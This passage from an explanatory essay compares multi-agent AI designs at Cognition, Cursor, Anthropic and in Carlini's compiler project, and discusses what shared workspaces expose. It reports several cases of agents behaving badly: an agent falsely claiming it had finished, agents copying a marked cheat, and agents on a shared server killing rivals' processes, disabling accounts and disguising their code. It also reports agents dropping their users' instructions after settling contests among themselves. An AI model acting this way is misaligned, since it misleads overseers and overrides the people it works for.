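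Much of the gain may come from reading more. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* reports that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Teams lost much of their advantage in the experiments that gave one agent an equal budget. Anthropic's 15-fold figure compares the team with a chat, not with the single agent it beat, so it does not show how unequal their budgets were.

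Anthropic also recommends that subagents save large results, such as code or reports, to shared storage and send the lead agent only a reference. Otherwise the lead agent has to copy the whole text through its own context, which uses tokens, or shorten it and lose details. With a reference, whoever needs the result can open the original.

### One writer at a time

The day before Anthropic's post appeared, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, the essay's first principle is to share full traces, the complete record of what each agent has read and done. The second is that actions carry unstated decisions, which can conflict.

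In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan gives the example of agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One agent builds the background and another draws the bird. Each follows its instructions, but the background looks like a Mario game and the bird seems to come from a third game. Nobody had specified the style, so each agent chose its own.

Full traces do not solve this if the agents work at the same time, because neither can report a choice it has not made yet. The theorems on summaries do not cover this problem because they concern evidence that already exists. Yan preferred agents that work in sequence, each seeing everything its predecessors did, so that one agent at a time combines the history and makes the decisions. On long tasks the history outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it, which again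 risks losing something important.

Yan made an exception for subagents that only read, because they can look through files and report back without making choices that conflict with other agents' choices.

Ten months later, Yan wrote on Cognition's blog that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes how Cognition uses such teams. After Devin writes a set of changes, a second agent reviews them without seeing Devin's trace. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set, and 58% of them are severe. Devin then decides which findings to act on, using what it knows of the user's instructions.

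Withholding the trace seems to contradict Yan's first principle. Cognition says a reviewer with a short context reasons better and is freer to question the instructions. This agrees with the experiments on crowded contexts, but the bug count does not establish it without a count of false alarms and a comparison with a reviewer that had the full trace.

Cognition also lets a small, cheap model consult a stronger one. The company found that the small model should send a copy of its full context and ask a broad question, such as "what should I do?" This resembles the *TeamGym* result, in which coordinators lost information by asking questions that were too narrow. The first small model that Cognition tried was poor at recognising when it needed help, so it often didn't consult the stronger one.

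Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinating Devin that divides larger jobs among other Devins. Each one works in its own virtual machine and reports back to the coordinator, which resolves conflicts and compiles the results. The coordinator can also read an agent's full record, send the agent corrections or terminate it. The managed agents write in parallel, each on a separate piece of the job. Cognition has not settled how one agent should pass on a discovery that affects the others' work.

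### Equal agents at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, began with the decentralised design that Cognition rejects. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes early experiments in which agents of equal status coordinated through a shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its claim. A lock allowed only one agent at a time to change the file.

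Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have without the waiting. A lock can easily cause this. If each task takes an agent three minutes and needs the lock for one of those minutes, the team can finish at most one task a minute, which three agents could do on their own.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This reduced the waiting, but with nobody in charge, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

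Assigning roles helped, but only after several attempts. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a version with a fixed plan had to wait for its slowest worker, as the preassigned teams did in the controlled coding experiment. Another version had a single agent both plan and supervise. That agent stopped delegating, did the work itself and said it had finished when it had not.

In the design Cursor kept, a planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to subplanners. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers, then sends its planner a report that includes its concerns and any departures from the plan. The planners combine these reports and decide what to do next, while the workers' code goes straight into the shared project.

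Cursor first had a central agent check and merge all the code from hundreds of workers, but removed it when it became a bottleneck. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the fleet down, because many agents would rush to fix the same small mistake. Cursor instead tolerated a low, steady rate of errors and suggests fixing them before release. The guards could not leave mistaken actions to be fixed later, because wrongly disconnecting a server immediately stops the accounts department from working.

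The fleet ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Those figures measure activity, and Lin later conceded that the browser was far from polished. Lin also thinks that the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the choice of model or the software that connected the agents. Architecture therefore cannot account for all of the improvement from one design to the next.

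### A compiler without an orchestrator

In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reported that sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The copies had no planner or other leader and could not message one another.

The agents coordinated through a folder of claims, a shared code repository and a set of tests. An agent that started a task added a small file naming it to the folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version control system, git, forced the second to choose another. Agents took each other's changes from the repository and added their own to it. The tests showed which parts of the compiler still failed.

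Carlini's agents had locks too, but each lock covered one task. A forgotten lock would block only that task, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same file. The teams also used different models on different projects, so the type of lock may not be the only reason their results differed.

The tests mattered more once the easy tasks ran out. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Then the team tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was a single task that succeeded or failed as a whole, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

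Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault lay outside that selection. If it failed, the agent could narrow the selection and try again. If one file in 1,000 were faulty, halving the number of candidate files each time would find it in about ten attempts. Different selections led agents to different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. Some files worked separately but failed in pairs, so the pairs also had to be searched for.

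The agents chose their own tasks, but Carlini decided what counted as success and put most of his effort into the tests. Authority was therefore more centralised than the lack of an orchestrator suggests. Carlini warns that without a nearly perfect test, the agents will solve the wrong problem.

The project cost just under $20,000 and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three processor families. The compiler still needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Anyone can inspect the code, and Willison (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed by it, which makes the result more credible than a company's internal score. However, Carlini did not run a team with an orchestrator on the same task for comparison.

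### Larger teams and stronger models

In July 2026, Cursor compared its old and new designs by giving both the same models, the same time and the same job, which was to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). The agents did not know about the test suite Cursor used to grade them. After four hours, the new design passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%.

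The difference was greatest with the model Grok 4.5. Cursor paused the old design's run within two hours because the agents were spending most of their effort on merge conflicts, which occur when agents make overlapping changes that the software cannot combine.

| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
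| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

Both designs had planners and workers, so this division alone was not enough to prevent the chaos. In the new design, planners had to make sure that no two branches of the project decided the same question. They recorded their decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision linked to it. Another agent reconciled documents that contradicted each other.

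Cursor also reversed Lin's January conclusion that workers could handle conflicts themselves. Lin now found that they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. The new design gives each conflict to a neutral agent. Unlike the central agent that Cursor had removed, it handles only conflicting changes, so other changes do not have to wait for it.

The comparison is stronger evidence than the earlier accounts, but Cursor changed many things at once and Lin describes no repeated runs. It also compares one fleet with another, so it does not show whether either was better than a single agent. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both designs eventually passed every test. Better coordination did not raise the final score in that case, but it produced a smaller program, with 9,908 lines of code compared with the old design's 64,305.

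Fleets with strong planners and cheap workers produced work of similar quality to fleets with strong models in both roles, at a much lower cost. A fleet with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner cost $1,339, while one that used GPT-5.5 for both roles cost $10,565. Cursor did not try weak planners with strong workers, the combination that did slightly better in Kim and colleagues' web-browsing experiments.

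Anthropic tested teams without assigned leaders in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They shared findings on a forum and reviewed one another's work, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and genuine. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

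That is about three times as many flaws per token, but around half of the team's flaws were in places the independent agents had not been told to search. In the core code that both groups searched, they were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so using both methods would find more than either alone. This is a reason to assign logs to the four guards while leaving them some freedom to follow a lead elsewhere.

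Agents had more trouble when their work depended on one another's. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build an online fantasy game in a shared repository, and all the games were poor. Teams running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but merged few of them. Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 teams both shared files and merged most of their changes.

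Telling the agents to obey a "CEO", or giving them fixed roles, made little difference to the games. This seems to conflict with Cursor's experience, but Anthropic changed only the instructions, whereas Cursor's software also controlled which agent received each task and report.

Stronger models have not removed the problem of unshared facts either. Anthropic repeated the hidden-profile task with groups of four agents. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

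Some companies now use large teams of agents on real products. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days for about $165,000. But such projects may be far from typical. The same article cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a human intervened.

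### What a shared workspace exposes

Carlini's repository, Anthropic's forum and Cursor's design documents are examples of a third option, besides a fusion centre and direct messages. Agents leave their work in a common store, and each one reads what it needs. No agent has to summarise everything, and one that joins late can still see the original material. If the store keeps old versions, an investigator can also find out who wrote an entry and undo it.

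Cursor's new design includes a "Field Guide", a set of notes that agents write for their successors, and the software loads the guide's index into every agent at the start. A false entry in the index could mislead the whole fleet, whereas a false report from one worker misleads just the planner that reads it. In Vaid's experiments, agents quickly copied a cheat from a shared record, even when the cheat was marked as rejected.

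Entries can also go out of date. Suppose the mail agent writes in the guards' case file that the accountant is abroad, which explains the foreign login. If the accountant flies home the next day, the note will make a real intrusion from abroad look innocent. Cursor limits the length of the Field Guide, so agents have to choose what to keep, but short notes can go out of date too. Rejecting edits made from an old version of a file doesn't help an agent that reads an outdated note and acts on it elsewhere.

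Version control detects overlapping changes but not contradictory decisions made in different places. In Cursor's old Grok run, agents built three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. In the case file, one guard could likewise record an upload as a backup while another listed it as stolen data, and the software would accept both.

A workspace can also hide gaps in checking. *I told a sub-agent to check before committing* (2026), a developer's account of working with a chain of agents, describes a report that no tests had failed, with one further sentence that revealed a gap in the checking. If a later summary had dropped that sentence, everyone relying on the result would have assumed the work was safe.

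Agents that can change a shared workspace may fight over it. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to each rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared server. None knew about the others at first. They stopped one another's processes, disabled accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

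Agents can end a conflict by settling among themselves a question that their users should decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. If two guards disagree about shutting down the mail server, the company would want them to call the engineer rather than settle it themselves.

In software teams, a compiler or a test can reject much of the faulty work before other agents build on it. No such test can establish whether an upload was a backup or a theft, so each conclusion in the guards' case file should include its date and a link to the log lines behind it. Another guard can then check the evidence before acting.
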